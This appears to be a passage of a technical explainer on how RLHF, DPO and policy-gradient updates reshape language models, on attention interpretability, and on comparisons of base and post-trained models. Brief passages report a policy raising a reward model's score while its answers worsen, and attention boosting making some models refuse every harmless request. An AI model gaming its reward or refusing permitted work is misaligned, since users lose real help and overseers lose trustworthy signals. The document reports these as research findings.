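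The optimum is a compromise between increasing the reward and limiting the penalty. At β = 1, the starting model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so *J* = 0.5. A policy that always writes "Dear" has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1 / 0.1) = 2.30, so *J* = −0.30. The optimal policy, shown in the table, has an expected reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, so *J* is about 0.77.

Korbak and colleagues note that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief on new evidence. The starting model acts as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the evidence. On this reading, RLHF reweights what the model could already write. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probability, so if raters are evenly split between formal and casual letters,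 the trained model writes them in the same proportions as the starting model.

If a clear majority of raters, 73%, prefer "Dear" to "Hey", the reward for "Dear" is higher by 1. At β = 1, two letters that started out equally probable would end up with relative probabilities of 73% and 27%, the same split as among the raters. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles. At that value, the letter with "Dear" would be about 22,000 times as probable as the one with "Hey" at the optimum, and the minority's preference would practically disappear.

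### One policy-gradient update

The formula gives the target, but developers still have to find weights that produce it. They can't follow the slope of the reward back through the network, as in pretraining, because the model samples each token at random and that step has no slope. Policy-gradient methods get around this by using the fact that the slope of π(*y*) equals π(*y*) times the slope of log π(*y*). This makes the slope of the objective an average over answers the policy generates, which developers can estimate from a sample of those answers. An older version of Lambert's RLHF Book describes REINFORCE, the simplest such method, in these terms.

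For one prompt *x* and one sampled answer *y*, the update is

θ_new = θ + η (*R*(*y*) − *b*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, η is the step size, and ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) lists the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to each weight. *R*(*y*) is the reward minus the answer's share of the penalty, β log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)). The baseline *b* is roughly the average *R* for this prompt. If the answer scores above average, the update moves every weight in the direction that makes the answer more probable, and if it scores below average, in the opposite direction. Subtracting *b* makes individual updates vary less without changing the average update.

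At the start of training on the three letters, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the penalty is zero and the average reward is 0.5. Suppose the policy writes the "Dear" letter, whose reward of 2 is 1.5 above average. For simplicity, let the only weights be the three scores that go into the softmax. The slopes for "Hey", "Hello" and "Dear" are then −0.6, −0.3 and 0.9, and with η = 0.1 the scores change by −0.09, −0.045 and 0.135. The probability of "Dear" rises from 10% to 12.1%. If the policy had written "Hey" instead, with a reward 0.5 below average, the probability of "Hey" would have fallen from 60% to 59.2%. Training repeats such small steps many thousands of times.

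The reward scores the whole answer, but log π(*y* | *x*) is a sum over its tokens, and the update multiplies each token's term by the same factor *R*(*y*) − *b*. If a good letter contains one clumsy sentence, the update also makes that sentence more probable. This effect averages out only over many samples, as the same sentence appears in letters with lower scores. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, makes each token of a given example more probable and cannot mark an answer as bad.

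### Why training only approximates the optimum

In the example, *Z* was a sum of three numbers. Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10¹¹² different continuations. *Z* then has too many terms to add up, so training has to move toward π\* without computing it. They measured how close training came on an artificial task with a known reward. For policies that had not moved far from the starting model, they could estimate the optimum by drawing many continuations and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, the policies scored well below the optimum at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

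Korbak and colleagues warn that training may never reach the optimum, π\*, however long it runs, because there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces exactly the probability π\* assigns to each answer. Even a policy that reached π\* would be optimal only for the reward model's score, which is an estimate of what people want, and a policy can raise that score while its answers get worse. The KL penalty gives limited protection against this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, at the same distance from the starting model, the penalty yielded a higher score from the reward model but no more true reward, so stopping the training early would have done about as well.

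The rule that zero stays at zero also works differently in practice, because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero. Every answer is possible in theory, but the policy learns only from answers it samples. If it samples no good answers and the ones it does sample all score the same, *R*(*y*) − *b* is zero and the reward has no effect.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. The reward was 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, apart from a penalty on length. Qwen2-7B produced the quotation in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% after. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to only 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples, before or after training. When they first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the quotation, so that it started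 at 43%, the same reinforcement learning took it to 100%. This last result is stronger evidence than the comparison between models because they deliberately changed the starting probability of one model.

Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit for answers close to the quotation, and Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, credit for intermediate steps raised another model's success rate from 4% to 92%, whereas an all-or-nothing reward raised it only to 10%. Partial credit helps because the policy can find nearly right answers first, and reinforcing them makes the right one easier to find. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the starting model. That conclusion is a little strong, since the two successful models started at 0.5% and 4%. A version of the mathematics model that they had trained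 away from the right answer earned more partial credit as training went on, but never solved the problem.

### Why a change spreads to other prompts

The derivation of the optimum treats each prompt separately, but a real update changes weights that all prompts share.

A model with two weights illustrates how an update on one request can affect others. Suppose its score for "Dear" minus its score for "Hey" is *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂, where *f*₁ is 1 if the user wants a letter and *f*₂ is 1 if the request concerns an invitation. An update on the dinner invitation, which has both features, raises each weight by 0.2 and the score difference by 0.4. For a letter of complaint to a landlord, which has only the first feature, the difference rises by 0.2, even though no rater compared two such letters. For a recipe, which has neither feature, the difference does not change.

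The general rule for a small update on prompt *x* and answer *y* is

change in log π(*y*′ | *x*′) ≈ η (*R*(*y*) − *b*) × [∇ log π(*y*′ | *x*′) · ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

The bracket contains a dot product of two lists of slopes. It is large and positive when the same changes to the weights make both *y* and *y*′ more probable. When it is negative, reinforcing one answer suppresses the other. This is why training has side effects, which are hard to foresee because the lists have billions of entries and change during training.

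*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits a token-by-token version of this product into two parts. The first part depends only on how similar the model's final activations are in the two contexts. In the two models Tomihari measured, activations for different examples were fairly similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 would mean the same direction). As long as the similarity is not negative, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other, whatever the context. Rewarding "Dear" in a letter would then push "Dear" up slightly even in a recipe. The second part, which involves the slopes of the rest of the network, can distinguish contexts better. Tomihari uses the first part to explain why answers become less varied after reinforcement learning, arguing that the policy mostly samples tokens it already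 favours and that rewarding them makes it more confident.

However, training on one kind of prompt does not always change other abilities much. Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 models with rewards assigned at random. With 100 mathematics prompts, the fine-tuned version's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, but general knowledge slipped only from about 65% to 62% and instruction-following from about 79% to 77%. With 10,000 prompts on mixed subjects, all three abilities collapsed. In the update formula, a purely random reward should have no effect on average, because it strengthens and weakens every answer equally. The damage must therefore come from chance in the samples or from features of the algorithm that the simple formula leaves out. Even so, these results are good evidence that the choice of prompts partly determines where a change appears.

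### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a reward model, a policy that keeps writing new answers, and a copy of the starting model for the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula for the optimum makes the separate reward model unnecessary. The formula gives the best policy for any reward, so it can also be read backwards, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best. For two answers to the same prompt, the unknown β log *Z* cancels:

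*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂) = β log(π\*(*y*₁) / π₀(*y*₁)) − β log(π\*(*y*₂) / π₀(*y*₂))

In the example with β = 1, training raised the probability of "Dear" from 0.1 to 0.343 and lowered that of "Hey" from 0.6 to 0.279. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 1.23 for "Dear" and −0.77 for "Hey". They differ by 2, which is the original gap between the two rewards. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so the probabilities before and after training are enough to apply it.

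Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward model's scores, and trains the policy to predict people's choices. For a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, the error is

−log σ(β log(π(*y*_w) / π₀(*y*_w)) − β log(π(*y*_l) / π₀(*y*_l)))

where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*)) turns a lead into a probability. At the start, π equals π₀, so the lead is 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the error is 0.69. Ordinary gradient descent then pushes the preferred answer up relative to the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

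With unlimited data and a network that can represent any probabilities, DPO and RLHF would have the same optimum. In practice they can produce different policies, partly because standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while a policy-gradient method keeps scoring the policy's latest answers. The DPO error also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If training halves the probability of both answers, the error stays the same, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

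Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion weights. DPO did better than RLHF at controlling sentiment and at least as well at summaries and single replies. Many open models were trained with it from late 2023, after developers found that it needed a smaller step size. Lambert thinks methods based on reinforcement learning still perform better, although he admits that their advantage is hard to quantify.

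DPO successfully trains models on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so neither is essential to the change in behaviour. Korbak and colleagues argue more generally that RLHF succeeds because it moves the model toward a sensible target distribution. They point out that maximising reward alone makes language models degenerate, and that other ways of approaching such a target work comparably well.

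### Post-training in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several training signals, which also include automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. In Lambert's account, Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million example answers, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 relied much more on checkable problems and added reward models for general preferences in the last stage. Its reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning's share of computing power has been growing since.

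Preferences no longer have to come directly from people. In AI feedback, a language model compares answers according to written principles. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early version in which people contribute only the text of the rubric and the model produces the preference data. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a well-known example of AI feedback.

All of the mathematics carries over to AI feedback, but a reward lead of 1 now means that the AI judge would choose an answer 73% of the time. The formulas can't be used to predict whether people would agree with the judge.

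Checkable tasks need no Bradley-Terry model, because the checker supplies the reward directly. The penalised objective that Clay and colleagues give for such tasks is the one used in RLHF up to a constant factor, so the optimum has the same form. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the starting model is right with probability *p*, the optimal policy is right with probability

*p* exp(1/β) / (*p* exp(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

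A model that starts at 10% would reach 45% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1, while a model that starts at zero would stay at zero. Every correct answer gets the same factor, so the optimum preserves the ratio between the probabilities of an elegant proof and a clumsy one. If the program checks only the final result, the same is true of a sound argument and a lucky guess. The policy-gradient update works the same way for checked answers as for human preferences, and its effects spread through the shared weights by the same rule. If a developer sets β to zero, the formula for the optimum no longer applies, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the model it started from.

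## Laboratory experiments on attention

Researchers study how a trained model's attention heads use context by switching heads off, replacing the attention weights, or increasing the attention to an instruction, and comparing the output before and after. These interventions have identified heads that a model needs for particular tasks and shown that models follow an instruction more often when attention to it is increased. The attention weights themselves, however, are a poor guide to why a model gave an answer.

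### How an induction head works

Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, are among the best-understood parts of a language model. Suppose the context is "Mira Voss laughed Mira", with one token per word, and the name never occurred in training. A model can still predict "Voss", using two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, one head attends from each token to the token before it and adds a mark to the running total. "Voss" now carries the mark "after Mira", and "laughed" carries "after Voss".
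2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the last token, "Mira", which matches the key of any token marked "after Mira".
3. The head therefore attends to "Voss" and copies it, which raises the score of "Voss" as the next token.

With invented scores, the induction head's calculation at the last token looks like this:

| Token | Mark | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
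| Mira | none | 0 | 0.01 |
| Voss | after Mira | 5 | 0.98 |
| laughed | after Voss | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mira | after laughed | 0 | 0.01 |

Once "Voss" is in the context, the same two heads find the word that followed it earlier, "laughed", and predict it, so they can repeat a passage of any length. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorised word pairs.

*Induction heads—illustrated*, an online walkthrough, describes a second way to build the circuit. The earlier head attends from the second "Mira" to the first and copies its position, and the later head attends to the next position. This version seems to form less easily in training.

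### Evidence from small and large models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens of a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the average error at the 50th token minus the average error at the 500th, and tracked it during the training of 34 models.

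In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. (At 0.4, the probability of the right token is typically about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.) The rise came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads also formed. The predictions also changed as one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

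Olsson and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the timing. Models may learn at this stage to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at once. They therefore tried two interventions. First, they changed the architecture so that each key mixed the current token's key with the previous token's, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner than usual. Second, they removed individual heads from small trained models. In models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

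They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and known mechanisms |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

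The evidence in the last column is weaker because the researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One attended from words in a German sentence to the matching places in its English and French versions. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier lines, which makes it plausible that the copying circuit also handles loose analogies. However, a few selected heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

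### Heads that carry a task summary

Users who put examples in a prompt want the model to do the same task on a new input, and the error at the 500th token is a poor measure of whether it can. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured this ability directly. Their prompts gave ten input-output pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new input. They compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output carries a summary of the task.

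To find function vector heads, researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. If the replacement raised the probability of the right answer, the head's output must have carried information about the task.

The researchers then disabled heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and tested the models on 19 tasks. Disabling function vector heads lowered accuracy most, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads, but some heads score highly on both measures. When the researchers left the top 2% of function vector heads intact, disabling induction heads was no worse than disabling random heads in models with more than 1 billion weights.

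Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. When they used the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million weights. Their own measure is closer to what people usually mean by learning from a prompt, and its results give good reason to doubt that induction heads account for most of this learning in larger models.

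The two kinds of head may still be related. In the models whose training the researchers could follow, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that induction heads help function vector heads develop, but confirming this would require preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still appear.

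Other tasks depend heavily on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose patterns they had to learn from the context. Disabling all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, and made a model with 3 billion weights do much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

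Neither kind of head directly explains why a chatbot obeys "reply formally". That instruction contains no sequence to continue and no examples to summarise.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many researchers once displayed attention weights as an explanation of a model's output. If a model classified a film review as negative and attended mostly to "waste", then "waste" was presumably the reason. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Such a network processes the text in both directions, computes a list of numbers for each word, and classifies the text using an average of these lists weighted by attention.

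"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's input, and how much the output changes if the word is deleted. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the first measure was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately.

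Then they kept everything else fixed and changed the attention weights. Randomly shuffling them often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the prediction was the same. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was hospital records that a network had classified as belonging to diabetic patients, where a few strongly indicative words seemed to determine the classification.

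Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search was too permissive because it chose new weights separately for every text and ignored the part of the network that normally computes them. The film reviews in the data average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

They ran four tests of their own:

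- They trained networks with equal attention to every word. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could hardly explain the predictions there. For diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found less remarkable.
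- They gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal ones.
- They trained whole networks to match the original predictions with different attention. This worked, but the attention weights could not differ as much as in the earlier search. On film reviews, the simple network scored only 0.700 with weights from such a model.

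Trained attention weights are therefore not arbitrary, since they help a network that did not produce them. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirm that a network can make the same predictions with clearly different attention, and they advise against treating attention as the only correct explanation of a decision. Jain and Wallace were right to warn against using heat maps to find which word caused an answer, even though their search exaggerated the problem.

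*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to rank input words by importance should use methods designed for that purpose. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied whether displaying attention increased people's trust in a model and their reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance, and concluded that even on these tasks it did not work as an explanation.

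Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the trouble, because the list for "was" could already contain information about "waste". The running totals in a transformer mix information in the same way. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, so a heat map would highlight a meaningless word. But an earlier head had added information about Zambia to the running total at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

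### Tracing why a head attends

Newer methods try to explain the attention weights instead of using them as the explanation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start by splitting each running total into features. These are directions in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle", and a separately trained network finds them. If the total at the attending token is *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … and the total at the other token is *b*₁*g*₁ + *b*₂*g*₂ + …, then, apart from scaling, a constant term and whatever the features miss, the score before the softmax is

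score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*W*_Q *f*ᵢ) · (*W*_K *g*ⱼ)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so the researchers can list the pairs that made the head attend.

They applied this to a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An earlier version of the method showed that the model attended to "Sally", but not why. The new version showed that the relevant heads matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

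They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to get this effect, because other heads compensated when some stopped attending. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough. Experiments that disable a few heads may underestimate those heads' importance for the same reason.

The researchers also used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not. Surprisingly, the model seemed to use these heads instead of recalling the banana's colour and comparing it with the question. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

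These are good causal explanations of single answers, but they don't yet explain what each head does. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps to measure the width of a line of text. The same head also joins the pieces of long words and connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, though for unknown reasons it connects year tokens strongly only from 1000 to 1986. The method of Kamath and colleagues also explains the score of only one pair of tokens at a time, while softmax makes all the earlier tokens compete. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for the signals that make a head attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the scores into readable components and measures how much remains unexplained.

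### Increasing attention to instructions

Researchers can test whether more attention to an instruction would help a model follow it, even if they don't know why a head attends to it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares three ways to increase this attention. PASTA reduces selected heads' attention to everything except the instruction. InstABoost adds a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores in all heads. SpotLight increases the instruction's share of attention in any head where it is below a target.

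Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, developed SpotLight at IBM. It adjusts the share of a model's attention that goes to an instruction, without changing the model's weights or the prompt. If the current share is ψ and the target is ψ\*, SpotLight adds log(ψ\*/ψ) to the score of each instruction token before the softmax. For example, if the share is 4% and the target is 10%, the instruction's part is multiplied by 2.5 and becomes 0.10, the rest stays at 0.96, and after rescaling the share is 0.10 / 1.06, or 9.4%.

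The experiment covered seven models with 3 to 72 billion weights and 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. With a target of 10%, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose for all seven models, for example from 42% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49% to 55% for Qwen2.5 72B. The seven-model average rose from 43% to 51%, while with PASTA it rose only to 44%.

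This is much better evidence than a heat map that attention to an instruction affects whether a model follows it. But the models still failed on about half the prompts, so a lack of attention is only part of the problem. Extra attention also did not improve responses to requests to be helpful or supportive, which Venkateswaran and Contractor think may depend more on a model's underlying abilities.

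Too much attention to an instruction harms a model's responses. With an extreme attention target, the model used as an illustration wrote incoherent text. In a test with harmful and harmless requests, SpotLight and PASTA were each used to emphasise an instruction to refuse the harmful ones. SpotLight increased refusals of harmful requests by 6.2% on average and left answers to harmless ones about the same. Under PASTA, two of the models also refused every harmless request.

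### Drift in long conversations

Chatbots sometimes follow the system prompt at first and depart from it later, which researchers call instruction drift. One simple explanation is that each new message takes some of the model's attention away from the system prompt. If a model attended equally to all tokens, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of the attention when the context reached 1,000 tokens and 4% at 5,000.

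*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) measured the share of attention that the model gave to the system prompt. The share fell over a conversation but levelled off while the model was writing a single turn, whereas equal attention to every token would predict a continued fall. This suggests that the other speaker's messages cause much of the decline. The paper reports that falling attention and instruction drift occur together, and presents it only as a hypothesis that the first contributes to the second.

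Venkateswaran and Contractor tested this more directly, using 300 conversations with five user turns and five instructions each, and keeping the model's replies in the context. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the conversation, but by only 9.3% when SpotLight maintained their attention to the instructions. For Granite 3.1 8B, the drop shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%. Fading attention therefore probably causes a good part of the drift in these models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. However, five turns is short for a chatbot conversation. The experiment also changed every attention head at once, so it can't show which ones matter. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still listed the role of the system prompt over a long conversation as a subject for future research.

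### Models with little or no attention

State-space models such as Mamba, like the older recurrent networks, respond to context without attention. They carry information forward in a state, a list of numbers of fixed length. A very simple version halves the old state at each token and adds the new token's value:

new state = 0.5 × old state + value

We can apply this to "the river bank", with the same values for water and money as in the earlier example: (0, 0) for "the", (1, 0) for "river" and (0.5, 0.5) for "bank". The state after "bank" is (1, 0.5). With "loan" in place of "river", it is (0.5, 1). If the two entries are again the scores for "flooded" and "lent", the probability of "flooded" is 62% after "river" and 38% after "loan". The context changes the prediction even though there is no attention and the weights stay the same.

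Old information in the state fades or gets crowded out. In this example, ten more tokens would reduce the contribution of "river" to less than a thousandth of its original size. Trained models retain information better, and Mamba can use the current token to adjust how much of the state it keeps. Still, compressing a long text into a fixed-size state creates the same bottleneck as in the early translation systems. Hybrid models use state-space or recurrent layers for much of the processing and some attention layers to look up exact details.

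The classifiers that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained with equal attention to every token illustrate that the need for learned attention depends on the task. Sorting news articles by topic requires only a general impression of the text, which a recurrent network can supply. An instruction about the exact wording of a reply, given thousands of tokens earlier, is much harder to keep in the network's compressed state.

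Preference training does not require attention. RLHF needs only two things from the model, the probability of each answer and the gradient of that probability, and recurrent and state-space models provide both. The networks that learned backflips and Atari games from human comparisons in 2017 had no attention layers. Developers could use the same procedure to train a language model that has no attention layers, but rewarding it for obeying the system prompt would help only to the extent that its state still contained the prompt.

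## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

In theory, an idealised form of RLHF changes the probabilities of answers the model could already write. Researchers can check this on real models by giving a model the same prompts before and after training. They have found large changes in how models answer and smaller changes in the models' knowledge, but few of these comparisons separate the effects of RLHF from those of other training stages.

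### InstructGPT

GPT-3 learned only to predict text, so it often failed to do what a user asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they selected with a screening test, and trained the model in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote the answers.
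2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on these pairs.
3. They trained the fine-tuned model against the reward model with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and a KL penalty.

The contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the InstructGPT with 175 billion weights to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion, so training on human feedback affected their preferences more than a hundredfold increase in size did. The small model did not necessarily contain more knowledge, since a judge may prefer a plain answer to the question over a more informative text about something else.

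Some of GPT-3's disadvantage came from its prompts. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would follow it, and the text they chose contained a few examples. With this text added, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested the model from the first stage, which makes their work more informative than most later comparisons. InstructGPT beat this first-stage model 73% of the time. Both models had learned from the same example answers, so the difference comes from the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The content of the training data also mattered. Two versions of GPT-3, each fine-tuned on a different public collection of language tasks, beat the first-stage model only 27% and 30% of the time.

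Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of the contractors who trained it. This is weak evidence about people in general, because both groups came from the same agencies and over 96% of the training data was in English.

On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at reading comprehension, at choosing plausible endings for passages, and at translating French into English. Adding next-token training on data like GPT-3's original training data during reinforcement learning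 greatly reduced these declines, and the contractors liked the answers just as much.

### Which tokens change

Preference comparisons show that people like the new answers better, but not what has changed in them. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared next-token probabilities. Their main example was Llama 2, for which Meta had published both a base model and a chat model. The chat model answered 1,000 requests, always writing its most probable token. At every position, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

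The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In a 200-token answer, about 45 tokens would therefore differ from the base model's first choice, and about 16 of those would fall outside its top three. Many of those 16 would be words such as "However", "Here", "cannot" and "sorry", used to greet the user, introduce a list, add a warning or refuse. Facts changed much less. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices already included the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's size and weight.

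The two models differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's chosen token was on average within the base model's top five. In the Chihuahua example, the opening "Thank you for asking! The" was enough for the base model to complete the answer fluently.

These percentages overstate how similar the models would seem to a user, because the base model always receives the chat model's text up to that point. If positions were independent, the base model would have only an 8% chance of choosing the same ten tokens in a row (0.777¹⁰). Without the chat model's text, a base model may repeat the question or invent more questions. The percentages also count every token equally, although starting with "Sorry" can determine whether the user gets any help.

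The shares and words were similar for two models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. So the pattern comes from post-training in general and isn't specific to RLHF.

### Whether post-training is superficial

Lin and colleagues tested the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that post-training mainly teaches a model which style and format to use with users, while its knowledge and skills come from pretraining. The name comes from LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples produced a surprisingly good assistant.

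If post-training adds little more than a style, a prompt should be able to supply that style. The researchers wrote a prompt of 1,011 tokens, which they call URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers. The examples open by engaging with the question, give a detailed list where one is appropriate, and close with a friendly summary. GPT-4 graded the results for qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded safety, on a scale from 1 to 5:

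| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Released post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (fine-tuning and RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (fine-tuning only) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (fine-tuning and RLHF) |

With the prompt, the smaller Llama 2 closed about nine tenths of the gap to its post-trained version, and the two stronger base models scored higher than theirs. Ordinary examples in a plain style raised the smaller Llama 2's score only to 3.18, so the style of the examples accounted for much of the improvement. The safety score also rose, from 1.57 without examples to 4.29 with three and 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for the chat model.

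This is good evidence that strong base models already have most of what they need to answer ordinary questions, but weaker evidence that post-training is unnecessary. The researchers modelled their examples on ChatGPT's style, so the prompt contains some of what ChatGPT learned in post-training. The graders were also post-trained models, although human judges agreed with them on 87.8% of paired comparisons. In the InstructGPT study, human judges still preferred InstructGPT by a wide margin when GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt.

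Lin and colleagues expect that coding, mathematics and work as an interactive agent may still require training. The open models they tested were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL.

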